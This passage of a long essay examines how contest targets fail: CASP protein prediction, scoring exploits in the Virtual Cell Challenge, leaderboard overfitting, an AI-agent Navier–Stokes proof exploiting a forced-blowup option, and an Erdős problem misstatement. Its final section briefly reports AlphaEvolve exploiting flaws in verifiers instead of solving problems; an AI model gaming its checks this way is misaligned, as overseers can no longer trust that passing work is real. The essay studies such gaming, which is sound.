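A benchmark is saturated when the best entries score so close to the highest achievable score that further improvement can no longer be measured. The best scores for single proteins rose slightly between 2020 and 2022 and hardly rose between 2022 and 2024, despite the release of AlphaFold 3.

For single proteins the limit is below 100, because the experimental structures contain errors. In 2020, CASP had measurements from nuclear magnetic resonance, one of the laboratory methods, for three proteins. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* reports that AlphaFold 2's models fitted the measurements for two of them at least as well as the official answers did. In crystals, neighbouring molecules can press parts of a protein out of their natural shape, so an entrant that matched every official answer perfectly would have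 reproduced these distortions.

The organisers have responded by changing what they test. After 2020 they dropped the categories for contacts and refinement, and in 2022 they tried out new ones for RNA, drug-like molecules and proteins with several shapes. The contest began with single proteins, but by 2024 it had nine broad categories, according to *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024*. That year the organisers also made complexes harder to predict by initially withholding the number of copies of each chain. Many groups still worked out the numbers for about 70% of the complexes.

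In 2026, CASP17 gave antibodies and other immune complexes their own category and limited ordinary proteins to difficult kinds, such as very large ones and those with few known relatives (CASP, 2026). As a rule of thumb, the organisers told laboratories that a structure is probably too easy if AlphaFold 3 can model it well. In total, 269 groups registered, 74 of them automatic servers.

The CASP17 conference opened in Rome on 30 November 2026. That day 毛 and 杨 (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had come first in several categories, including single proteins, immune complexes and complexes overall. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects from their results. Xinhua gave rankings but no accuracy scores, so first place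 in immune complexes could mean that the team solved most of them or only a few more than its rivals.

Changing the test between rounds is fairer than changing it during one, as the organisers of the car XPRIZE did, but it makes progress harder to measure. A lower average score may only mean that the new proteins are harder. The rule of thumb may also distort comparisons. Suppose two methods, A and B, each succeed on half of all proteins, independently of each other. If the organisers keep only the proteins on which A fails, A will score zero and B will still score 50%, although they are equally good. Anyone who compares a new method with AlphaFold 3 on CASP17's proteins should allow for this.

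### Why this target worked

CASP's criterion was unusually close to its aim. Entrants cannot improve their scores by changing a protein's shape, the way people can collect a bounty on dead cobras by breeding them. Unless the experimental structure leaks, the only practical way to place nearly every residue within 1 Å of its measured position is to predict the structure well.

Each CASP round also uses different proteins, and entrants get no scores until the round is over, so they cannot adjust their methods to the test as Netflix's entrants could by learning from the leaderboard. They can still train on everything that laboratories have published, as the organisers want them to.

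CASP assessors have little reason to favour anyone, since they cannot enter the category they judge. Maskelyne, by contrast, joined the Board of Longitude while promoting a rival to Harrison's watch. CASP also offers no prize money, so its organisers save nothing by finding fault with a good entry.

These features explain why people believed the 2020 result, but achieving it also depended on data. AlphaFold 2 learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades and billions of dollars of public money collecting. The poor results for RNA, where such data is scarce, suggest that contests hoping to copy CASP's success will achieve much less without comparable data, even if they are well designed.

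Nobody knows whether DeepMind would have solved the problem without CASP. The contest probably helped, because the company wanted a clean test and its 2018 program built directly on methods that other CASP entrants had developed.

### What CASP depends on

Laboratories supplied about 1,300 test structures over the first sixteen rounds. They receive no payment, and they must keep the structures out of papers, talks and public databases until the groups have submitted their predictions. In return, CASP offers them co-authorship of papers about the results. The organisers say good test cases are harder to find now that they need particular kinds of difficult structure. If better predictions lead laboratories to solve fewer structures, the supply could shrink further.

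The laboratories also help judge whether predictions are useful, a judgement that a score for distances cannot replace. *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16* collects their views. For several complexes, they found the models accurate enough to draw biological conclusions from.

CASP has limited power over its entrants. It expects speakers to describe their methods as fully as they would in a published paper, but DeepMind did not do so at the 2020 conference. The organisers said they could not insist on full code and data, and they had no prize money to withhold. DeepMind published the method and much of the code the following year.

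Rankings can also hide how similar the entries are. For the protein that Lupas's team provided in 2020, 12 of the 20 highest-ranked groups submitted a structure from the same public server, run by the Chinese company Tencent, sometimes with small changes. Competition can also split up the effort. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the other groups in 2020 probably had more people and computing power in total than DeepMind, but spread across many small, competing teams.

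Funding is another weak point. The US National Institutes of Health has paid for much of CASP's operation, including $638,990 in the 2024 financial year. The grant record, NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, lists an end date of 31 May 2025, almost a year before CASP17 released its first proteins. CASP17 went ahead, but the contest still needs continued funding for the staff who collect and score fresh test cases every two years.

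## Finding the gaps in a scoring rule: the Virtual Cell Challenge

A CASP assessor can lay a predicted protein structure over a measured one and see how far each part is out of place. A prediction of how a living cell will respond to a change is much harder to score, because the answer is a list of about 18,000 numbers and nobody is sure which matter most. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, started an annual contest for such predictions called the Virtual Cell Challenge. CASP inspired the contest, according to the institute's *Arc's Virtual Cell Initiative*. By October one of the leading entrants had named its model "Leaderboard Hacker", and some entrants had found ways to climb the leaderboard without learning anything about cells.

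### What entrants had to predict

A gene is active when the cell copies it into RNA, and biologists measure its activity by counting the copies. Silencing one gene often makes others more or less active. In an experiment called Perturb-seq, researchers silence a different gene in each of many groups of cells and then count the RNA in every cell. These experiments are expensive and slow. A program that could predict the results would let researchers try thousands of changes on a computer and test only the most promising ones in the laboratory. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, the aim is a model that can replace a real Perturb-seq experiment well enough to guide discoveries.

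For the first contest, Arc silenced 300 genes, one at a time, in human embryonic stem cells and measured about 300,000 cells. It gave entrants the results for 150 of the genes, used 50 for a live leaderboard and kept 100 for the final test (Yan, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *PRiMeFlow*). Most public data of this kind came from other types of cell, so entrants could not simply look up the answers. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions for a first prize of $100,000, and over 300 made a final entry.

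For each silenced gene, each entrant submitted a set of simulated cells, with an activity level for every gene in each cell. Entrants also submitted their own control cells, in which no gene was silenced, and the scoring software compared the simulated cells with these controls. Letting entrants supply the controls turned out to be a serious weakness, although it had looked harmless.

### Three scores with a floor at zero

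The software calculated three scores for each entry:

- Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap between the predicted and measured activity of each gene, after averaging over all the cells in which the same gene was silenced.
- The differential expression score (DES) concerns the genes whose activity a statistical test finds to be different from the controls. It is the share of the truly changed genes that the entrant's cells also show as changed. If silencing a gene changes five others and the entrant finds two of them, the score is 0.4. An entrant who flags more genes than really changed gets credit only for those with the largest predicted changes.
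- The perturbation discrimination score (PDS) measures whether an entrant can tell the silenced genes apart. The software takes the predicted effect of silencing gene A and ranks the real effects of silencing A, B, C and so on by their distance from it. The score is 1 if A's real effect is the closest and about 0.5 for guesswork.

The software then compared each score with a baseline, which predicts that silencing any gene will have the average effect seen in the training data. Matching the baseline earned 0 and a perfect score earned 1:

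points = (score − baseline) ÷ (perfect score − baseline), or 0 if this is negative

An entry's overall score was the average of its three results, usually multiplied by 100. In *virtual cell challenge*, the entrant lcmchris gives the baselines as 0.514 for PDS, 0.106 for DES and 0.027 for MAE. Since PDS could rise only 0.486 above its baseline and DES could rise 0.894, raising PDS by 0.01 added about 0.7 to the overall score, while the same increase in DES added less than 0.4. The second-place team noticed this and designed its model accordingly.

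In *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, LaPierre, who entered a simple statistical model, calls the formula's floor at zero the organisers' biggest mistake. Most genes hardly respond when another gene is silenced, and the measurements are noisy, so a cautious guess close to the average is very hard to beat on MAE. Almost every entry did worse than the baseline and got zero, whether it was slightly worse or wildly wrong, so teams had no reason to care how large their errors were. LaPierre reports that the winning entry's MAE was more than 37 times the baseline, and that this was the lowest among the top ten.

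The organisers explained this choice in a message that lcmchris quotes, saying that a model might do badly on one score and still be better than others on the rest. An unlimited penalty would also have given an MAE 37 times the baseline a score of −36, pulling the overall average down to about −12, on a scale where 1 is perfect, whatever the model had got right. LaPierre calculates that all of the top 50 would have finished below zero. A floor at −1 would have been a reasonable compromise, because it would have taken a third of the maximum overall score off such an entry without making the other two scores irrelevant.

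### Why bigger predictions scored better

Once MAE no longer constrained them, teams could raise their PDS by multiplying all their predictions by a large number. LaPierre explains this with a single measured gene, whose activity rises by 1 when A is silenced and by 0.1 when B is silenced. A correct prediction of 1 for A is closer to A's real effect than to B's by 0.9. A prediction of 10 is far too high, but it is 9 away from A's effect and 9.9 away from B's, so it is still closer to A's by 0.9. A cautious prediction of 0.55 is equally far from both. PDS therefore penalized underestimates but not overestimates.

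With many genes, exaggeration can turn a wrong match into a right one. The contest measured distance by adding up the gaps for all the genes. Let p be the predicted change in a gene, t the real change, and c the number by which the entrant multiplies every prediction. Once c·p is larger in size than t, the gap for that gene is

|c·p − t| = c·|p| − sign(p)·t

where sign(p) is +1 for a predicted rise and −1 for a predicted fall. Adding up the genes gives

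distance = c·Σ|p| − Σ sign(p)·t

The first term is the same for every real effect the software compares with the prediction, so only the second term can affect the ranking. The second term depends on the directions of the predicted changes, not their sizes.

Suppose silencing A changes the activity of three genes by (6, −1, 1), silencing B changes it by (0, −1, 1), and silencing C changes it by (−3, 2, 1). An entrant predicts (1, −3, 4) for A. The prediction has the right directions and the right total size, but it puts most of the change in the wrong genes.

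| Prediction for A | Distance from A's real effect | From B's | From C's | Closest match | Average error per gene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As made | 10 | 6 | 12 | B | 3.3 |
| Multiplied by 10 | 72 | 78 | 84 | A | 24 |
| Multiplied by 100 | 792 | 798 | 804 | A | 264 |

The original prediction matches B because B's effect is small, and a small effect is fairly close to almost everything. Multiplying the prediction by 10 gives a perfect match for A, although the predicted activity is far less accurate. Multiplying it by 100 instead makes the error another 11 times larger but leaves the match unchanged, because the prediction is still closer to A than to B by 6.

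Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked out this result in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score* and tested it on real measurements. They used the effects of silencing 115 genes in a line of leukaemia cells to predict the effects of silencing the same genes in Arc's stem cells. With the contest's distance measure, these predictions scored only slightly above 0.5, close to guessing. When they compared only the directions of the changes, the same predictions scored nearly 0.8. Adjusting each prediction to the correct total size hardly improved the contest score, but multiplying all the predictions by increasingly large numbers raised it steeply until it levelled off.

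The leukaemia data therefore held a lot of real information about stem cells, but the contest's score gave almost no credit for it until someone scaled up the numbers. Liu and colleagues insist that this effect is a property of the distance measure, not "hacking". They had an interest in saying so, because their team came third with a model that scaled up its predictions in this way. But they also proposed two repairs: scoring direction alone, or fixing the size of every prediction before measuring its distance.

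### High scores for random data

Other exploits needed no biological information. Shortly before the deadline, gmdbioinformatics reported in *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* that entrants were multiplying their scores by increasing the variance of their data or converting it to a different scale. These changes sometimes made random data score higher than the best models.

In *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans*, Chu explains how a change of scale could do this. Chu, who entered with classmates, found that the test most often flagged the most active genes as changed. It flagged some genes for about 100 of the 150 silenced genes in the training data. An entrant could therefore raise the DES by naming the same very active genes every time.

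A change of scale did this automatically. Suppose an entrant leaves the control cells as ordinary counts but replaces each count x in the simulated cells with the logarithm of 1 + x. A gene with a count of 100 appears to drop to 4.6, less than a twentieth of its level in the controls, while a gene with a count of 1 drops only to 0.7. Every gene appears to have changed, and the most active ones the most. Since the software kept only the largest changes, it scored the entrant only on the genes most likely to be right.

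The organisers updated the software to reject entries that used different scales for the two sets of cells. Chu then realised that an entrant could get round the check by setting the activity of every gene in the control cells to almost zero and submitting the average of the real control cells as the prediction for every silenced gene. The most active genes would again show the largest changes. Although this method predicts nothing specific to any silenced gene, it scored about 10 on the training data, compared with 5.8 on the leaderboard for one of Chu's earlier attempts. Chu had the idea too late to try it on the leaderboard.

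For each gene in the test, the organisers also told entrants how many cells they had measured and how much RNA a typical cell contained. Both figures tend to fall when silencing a gene harms the cells, so Chu could use them to estimate how many genes had changed in activity. With that estimate and a list of the most active genes, Chu more than doubled the baseline DES.

Harlan Stevens, one of Chu's classmates, had earlier tried replacing each gene in the test with the one in the training data whose name was most similar, so that ZNF204 might stand in for ZNF108. This scored 4.78, better than matching genes by their known functions and better than using real measurements from another cell line. The differences were small, and the software then had a coding error in the PDS, which the organisers later corrected. Genes with similar names are also sometimes related, so the method was not entirely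 arbitrary. Even so, matching genes by name should not score so well in a biology contest, and the result was a reason not to take the scores literally.

The DES could also be unfair to good models. LaPierre divided the real cells for each silenced gene into two halves and used one half to predict the other, which is about as good as a prediction can get. This scored only 39%. Some of the "changed" genes had no detectable activity in the control cells and almost none in the cells with the silenced gene, and LaPierre suspects that one or two stray RNA readings were enough to trigger the test. Each half had fewer cells than the full experiment, so the true ceiling may be somewhat higher. But if a repeat of the experiment scores about 40%, a perfect model would probably earn only about 11 of the 33 points that seemed to be available from the DES.

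### A second prize, then a new contest

By the time these problems became public, hundreds of teams had spent months working to the published rules, so the organisers decided that a drastic change to the scoring would be unfair. They corrected errors in the software, kept the three scores for the main prizes, and added a Generalist Prize of $100,000, the same amount as first prize. To award it, they took the 50 entries with the highest scores under the old rules, ranked them on seven measures, including the original three, and chose the entry with the best average rank.

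The Board of Longitude added conditions to the reward that Harrison was already working for, whereas Arc kept its original offer and added a second prize for what that offer had left out. This was fair to the entrants, though it doubled what Arc spent on first prizes. The new ranking also penalized large errors, which the original scores had not. Coming last of 50 on MAE instead of first would worsen an entry's average rank by seven places. But a careful model built without the exploits might not have reached the top 50, so the second prize could not fully make up for the faults in the original scores.

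Altos Labs, a biotechnology company, won the Generalist Prize with a neural network trained on about seven million cells. Much simpler models were not far behind. LaPierre's model came 38th under the original rules and tenth on the seven measures. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* describes a model, based on a method from 1970, that came 15th under the original rules. Turbine, which makes computer models of cells for drug research, argues that the 300,000 cells amounted to only about 300 useful data points, one for each silenced gene, because cells with the same gene silenced are so alike.

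Turbine also gives the best defence of the organisers. It describes the scores as a "reasonable first attempt" and much less flawed than critics made out, since each captured something different and nobody knows how RNA levels relate to the state of a cell. Without that knowledge, whether a model should get a few genes exactly right or many genes roughly right depends on what the model is for. This seems a fair defence of the choice of scores, but not of the floor at zero or the home-made control cells. The organisers could have found that both were unsafe by submitting some nonsense entries themselves.

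In August 2026 Arc opened a second contest. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* draws the lesson that a narrow scoring rule invites teams to work on the score instead of the biology. The new rules combined six measures, and Arc stopped providing training data. Entrants had to predict the effects of silencing genes in six cell lines from different tissues, and Arc showed them only the cells' initial state. It used three of the lines for the leaderboard and held back the other three for the final test.

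This task is also closer to the aim, because biologists need predictions mainly for cells that they can't easily grow or alter, such as rare types and diseased tissue. They can already run Perturb-seq on cells that grow well in a dish.

### The results of November 2026

The gene-sequencing company Illumina won by a wide margin, and Illumina (2026) credits its Billion Cell Atlas, a large collection of the company's own measurements. The scores and methods below come from DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese report that also relays Arc's analysis of the results.

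| Place | Team | Score | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Illumina's BioInsight AI Lab | 0.4399 | Its own atlas, covering more than 200 cell lines, and statistics for weighing up conflicting experiments |
| 2 | FlowState, two independent researchers | 0.3348 | 222 public datasets from 128 studies |
| 3 | X-team, from the drug company Xaira | 0.3263 | A large AI model trained on 37 million cells, corrected with earlier experiments |

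Less than 0.02 points separated second place from seventh. Arc found that two entries with the same average predictions could score 0.004 apart because they used different methods to turn the averages into individual cells. That difference is about twice the gap between third and fourth, so the exact order below first place means very little.

The leading teams all used much the same approach. They looked up what had happened when researchers silenced the gene in other cells, then adjusted the result to suit the new cells. Of the 300 genes in the test, 277 appeared in an earlier public experiment on one widely used cell line and 298 in earlier experiments on two others.

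One of the two weaknesses Arc's analysis identified was that the top ten models on the leaderboard had learned what cells have in common but not enough about how they differ. When real cells of different types lost the same gene, their responses had a similarity of 0.55, where 1 would mean identical responses. The models predicted similarities of 0.77 to 0.89. Measurement noise makes real responses look less alike than they are, so it may explain part of this gap unless Arc corrected for it.

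The models also predicted far too many changes. Silencing a gene typically changed 22 to 44 others detectably, but Illumina's model typically predicted about 500 changes and X-team's 122 to 136. Even if Illumina's 500 had included all 44 real changes, more than nine in ten would have been false alarms, and a laboratory following up the predictions would waste most of its time. This may have happened because the simulated cells were too uniform. When the cells in each group hardly vary, even a tiny average difference can be statistically significant.

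David Burke, who advises Arc on AI, said at the award ceremony that current models add little to a direct measurement from another cell line. A system that Google DeepMind announced on 1 December may be an improvement. Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, report that it recovers 49% of the achievable signal on one measure of changed genes, compared with 33% for a simple average of the responses. They also used it to search for drugs that would make thyroid cancer cells easier for engineered immune cells to recognise. In laboratory tests, some of the compounds it suggested helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, although the effect varied between cell lines. Such a result is better evidence that a model is useful than a high score on any of the contest's measures.

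### Gaming or science?

An entrant was gaming the score if the method did not serve the challenge's aim. A practical test is whether someone who only wanted to understand cells would have done the same thing. Nobody would set the activity of the control cells to zero to understand cells, so Chu's last idea was plainly gaming, as Chu agrees. Chu also argues that such attempts are useful because everyone learns from them what the data and the scores really measure. This is true only when entrants publish what they find, as Chu did.

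Borrowing measurements from other cells is legitimate, and a sensible biologist would do it first. The 2026 rules allowed any data, and Arc wanted models that could use the experiments researchers can run to predict the results of those they cannot. CASP's entrants similarly made their early progress by starting from the known structures of related proteins. But CASP reported separately on proteins with no known relatives, so everyone could see that the harder problem remained unsolved. Arc could likewise give a separate score for the responses that differ most from those in other cells, and include more genes that nobody has silenced before.

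Multiplying the predictions is harder to classify. The winning methods of 2025 used real biology, as Chu acknowledged after the results came out, and a team could not score well without predicting many directions correctly. But the multiplication added no biological information, and it made the predicted activity levels useless to anyone who read them literally. It seems to have been mild gaming on top of genuine work. Most of the blame belongs to the scoring rule, since a team that submitted realistic numbers would have lost to one that knew no more about cells but multiplied its predictions.

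The winner's account shows how hard it is to separate good modeling from exploiting the score. BioMap Research found that AI alone did not consistently beat simple statistics, so it gave its model information on how often each gene had changed in the training data and how active the gene normally was. Chu had used almost the same information to exploit the DES. Some genes do respond to nearly everything, and a good model should reflect that. It becomes a problem only when the scoring rule lets a team do well using that fact alone.

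### Netflix and the public leaderboard

A contest can also produce an honest, accurate winner that is of no use to the sponsor, as the Netflix Prize did. Netflix's criterion did not include running costs, so entrants kept adding models for tiny gains in accuracy. Netflix could have limited each entry's running time or asked its engineers to estimate the cost of deploying it.

Overfitting to a leaderboard is a different problem, because the score itself is misleading. Suppose the hidden answers are 4,000 yes-or-no labels. An entrant submits 400 sets of random guesses and looks at the published scores. The entrant then reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, so every set does slightly better than chance on those 4,000 labels. A majority vote of the 400 sets will get about 60% of them right. On any other data it will get 50%, because the entrant has learned a little about the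 hidden answers and nothing else.

The computer scientists Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a remedy in *The Ladder* (2015). Their leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by at least a fixed amount. Otherwise it repeats the old one. In the example, a set of random guesses typically lands within 0.8 percentage points of 50%. If the leaderboard starts at 50% and ignores improvements of less than three points, there is only about a 3% chance that any of the 400 sets will change the score. The entrant can no longer tell which sets to reverse, so the attack fails. Blum and Hardt proved that this method keeps the leaderboard close to the entrant's true performance even after a very large number of submissions. However, entrants don't find out about small but real improvements.

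Neither a Ladder nor a hidden test would have helped with the main faults in the Virtual Cell Challenge. The 2025 final used 100 genes that had never appeared on the leaderboard, and multiplying the predictions worked just as well on those because the fault was in the scoring formula. Leaderboard overfitting seems to have been a smaller problem. In 2026, leaderboard and final test scores agreed closely across 638 teams, although the top 20 changed places a good deal, with FlowState rising from fifth to second.

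### Exploits and repairs

Organisers can find many of these gaps before a contest opens by entering it themselves. They can submit random data, the same answer for every case, and a mediocre prediction multiplied by ten, none of which should score well. They can also submit the results of repeating the real experiment, which should score close to the maximum. A prize for the best exploit, paid before the main contest begins, would bring in people who are better at finding gaps than the organisers.

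| Exploit | Warning sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a score that has a floor at zero | The leaders are far worse than the baseline on it | Allow negative points down to a limit, or reject entries with very large errors |
| Exaggerating predictions to get a better match | Scores rise when the organisers multiply an entry by ten | Score direction alone, or fix the size of predictions first |
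| Using different scales for controls and predictions | Nearly every gene appears to change, and random data scores well | Have the organisers supply the controls |
| Naming the genes that usually change | The same answer for every case beats the baseline | Give credit only for differences from the average response |
| Using clues in the test's description | A model that sees only the description does well | Remove the details, or make them the same for every case |
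| Flagging too many genes | Models predict hundreds of changes where experiments find dozens | Deduct points for false alarms |
| Copying results from similar cases | Predictions are more alike than the real results | Report separately on unusual cases and on those with no precedent |
| Fitting to the leaderboard | Scores fall on new data | Use a Ladder, limit submissions and decide the prize on a separate test |
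| Adding complexity for tiny gains | The sponsor's engineers would not put the winner into service | Limit running costs, and pay for useful results along the way |

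## What AI research agents do with a fixed target

In September 2026, a group of about 10,000 AI agents proved a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of a $1 million prize that the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered since 2000. The proof meets the Institute's published terms but does not answer the version of the question that most specialists cared about. Two mathematicians working with AI settled that version in November, using a different method.

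### What the Clay Institute asked

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves. They apply Newton's second law to each small parcel of the fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f

The left side is the parcel's acceleration, where u is the velocity. The right side sums the effects of pressure p, viscosity ν (internal friction), and any outside force f, such as gravity. A second equation requires the fluid to be incompressible.

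Engineers rely on these equations to design aircraft and forecast the weather. But nobody knew whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed at some point could grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so the equations would stop describing a real fluid wherever a blowup occurred.

Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official problem description. *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (Fefferman, 2022) gives solvers "reasonable leeway" by letting them prove any one of four statements.

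| Statement | What it claims | Space | Outside force |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth | Infinite | None |
| B | The same | A pattern that repeats in every direction | None |
| C | Some smooth start and smooth force lead to a breakdown | Infinite | Allowed |
| D | The same | A pattern that repeats in every direction | Allowed |

Under these options, someone trying to prove that flows stay smooth could ignore outside forces, while someone trying to prove a breakdown could choose one. A and C could therefore both be true, because flows might always stay smooth without a force and still break down under a suitable one. Two rivals could then have met the terms with answers that sounded opposite. A blowup with no force would also have proved C, since zero counts as a smooth force, but C did not require it.

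Scientific American reported that most experts left the force out when they wrote down the problem, because they assumed any blowup would be the same with or without it.

### Eighty-eight hours

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company got its proof. On 1 September it heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Institute's prize problems. The rumour seems to have encouraged the company, as news of a rival's progress can in Bimpikis and colleagues' model. OpenAI used agents that ran on an unreleased model to work on every open Millennium problem. It assigned statements A and B to different groups of agents from those working on C and D.

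OpenAI also gave the agents some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and found a blowup that needed no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler result. It used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The successful group finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents working on Navier–Stokes had exchanged 2.7 million messages. Another model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

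OpenAI wanted to show what its model could do, and a famous problem with exact terms was a good way to do it, much as CASP had been for DeepMind. The prize money can hardly have been the attraction. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), and the company has said it will not claim the prize. It could not have collected before late 2028 anyway, because the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* require a solution to have been in print for at least two years before the Institute will consider it.

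The agents had a lot of human work to build on. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing blowups with outside forces, but their forces were too rough to meet the Clay terms. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used AI to extend this approach to smooth forces for the Euler equations, and they published the night before OpenAI did. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had adopted the approach after hearing of their progress. In Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck denied that the company had used the pair's prompts or proofs. OpenAI concedes that it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models.

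### Choosing the flow first

Producing a blowup is easy if the force can be arbitrary. One can write down a flow that reaches infinite speed, put it into the equation, and define the force f as whatever is left over. But this force normally becomes infinite too, which the Clay terms forbid. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* explains that the hard part is finding a flow that blows up while the leftover force stays smooth.

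The flow in the proof is a spinning column of fluid that gets narrower and faster. If τ is the time remaining before the blowup, the column's core changes roughly like this, where h is a fixed positive number below 1/100:

- radius: τ^(1/2)
- speed: τ^(−1/2 − h)
- energy: τ^(1/2 − 3h)

When the remaining time falls by a factor of 10,000, the radius shrinks a hundredfold and the speed rises at least a hundredfold. The energy in the core still falls by a factor of at least 75, because the core contains so little fluid by then. This matters because the terms also require the total energy to stay finite.

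In the ring where the column meets the calmer fluid around it, holding the flow together would take an infinite force. The proof adds ripples there that grow by drawing energy from the spinning fluid and then die away. They carry momentum across the ring and cancel the infinite part of the force. The remaining force is smooth, but so particular that nobody would expect to find it in a river.

### The problem people had in mind

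Two weeks later, Howlett called the outside force a "loophole" in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, told Howlett that the Clay problem was settled but "the main problem for the Navier-Stokes equations is not". By then three other mathematicians had proved that OpenAI's blowup disappears if the force is removed, so nobody could extend the method to the unforced case.

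"Loophole" seems too strong a word for it. Fefferman put the force into statement C on purpose, and told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled by the solution. Córdoba reasonably points out that every known fluid is under some outside force. The agents answered a real mathematical question that had been open to anyone for 26 years, and whose solution the Institute had said it would accept.

The difficulty arose because experts expected forced and unforced blowups to be either both possible or both impossible, so it hardly seemed to matter which one the terms required. The two turned out to be different problems, and people learned this only when somebody worked hard on the easier one. This is close to the extremal version of Goodhart's law.

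On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof of blowup with no outside force, along with a Lean version, relying heavily on AI. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), a post by the mathematician Terence Tao, outlines the method. Alpöge and Buckmaster used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution exists close to it. Specialists had expected a similar approach to work. With Matei Coiculescu, the pair also proved an unforced blowup for the Euler equations.

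About ten weeks passed between the result that met the target and the one that answered the question people had meant to ask. In a slower field it might have taken decades, and a sponsor that had paid for the first result would have had no prize money left for the second.

### A proof that few people understand

Even an unforced proof may not give mathematicians what they most want from the problem. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, calls solving such problems "only a proxy goal" for mathematical understanding. The answer has little practical use, since engineers already know fairly well when to trust their fluid simulations. A famous problem is valuable largely because people invent new ideas while trying to solve it.

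Tao (2026) warned on 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, that an AI solution might arrive in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". Early reactions gave this some support. Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians were getting little out of the proof.

Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain it, including which ideas are new and which are borrowed. Journals enforce this duty by sending back papers that fall short. Huiberts accuses OpenAI of ignoring it when the company released another 372 results in 719 documents, with poor attribution and some serious errors.

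The "so far" in Brumfiel's title matters, because understanding can probably follow an AI proof. Alpöge and Buckmaster described an early version of their Euler proof as the worst write-up in the history of mathematics, and spent weeks making it readable. Tao was then able to summarise its main ideas after a half-hour phone call with Buckmaster. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper begins with a physical description of the flow. But someone has to explain the proof, and neither the prize nor the Lean check requires that.

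### When the statement is wrong

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people still have to check that the statement is the one they meant, as Quanta Magazine notes. In November 2025, an AI system exposed a mismatch between the stated and intended versions of a problem from the mathematician Paul Erdős.

In Erdős problem 124, you choose several whole numbers as bases, say 3, 4 and 7, and list the powers of each:

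- 1, 3, 9, 27, …
- 1, 4, 16, 64, …
- 1, 7, 49, 343, …

Erdős asked whether every sufficiently large whole number can be made by adding different entries from these lists whenever the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, sum to at least 1. For bases 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which sum to exactly 1.

The mathematician Boris Alexeev gave the problem to Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the company Harmonic. Aristotle solved it within hours and checked the solution in Lean. The question as written has a short answer, but news spread quickly that AI had solved a problem open for almost 30 years.

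If the entries are taken in order of size and the next one is x, then for each base d, the powers already used add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Summed over all the bases, this gives at least x − 1, so x is at most one more than the total of the earlier entries. If those entries can make every number up to their total, including x extends the range without leaving a gap. For example, the entries before 9 are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4 and 7, which add up to 17 and can make every number from 0 to 17. Including 9 extends the range to 26. The range keeps growing in this way forever.

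The argument depends on using the 1s. Without them, the powers of 3, 4 and 7 cannot make 5 or 6. The harder version, which Erdős had published with three colleagues, excludes the smallest powers and requires that the bases have no common factor. As Tao explained on Mastodon at the time, Erdős left out a key condition when he restated the problem in two other papers, and the omission made the problem follow from a known result. Nobody seems to have noticed this until Aristotle solved that version.

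Finding the mistake was useful, but Aristotle's proof does not address the harder version. A sponsor who paid for each Erdős problem solved would have paid the full price for an easy exercise. The Lean check would not have prevented this, because the proof was correct.

### When the check is wrong

A target can also fail when its statement is correct but the test does not properly enforce it. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues ran into this problem repeatedly in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve asks a language model to rewrite computer programs, scores what each program produces, keeps the best programs and repeats. The researchers write the scoring program, called a verifier.

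"Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale" describes a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the verifier instead of solving the problem. Some verifiers could test a condition only at certain points, though it had to hold everywhere. Others relied on cheap language models that gave unreliable answers.

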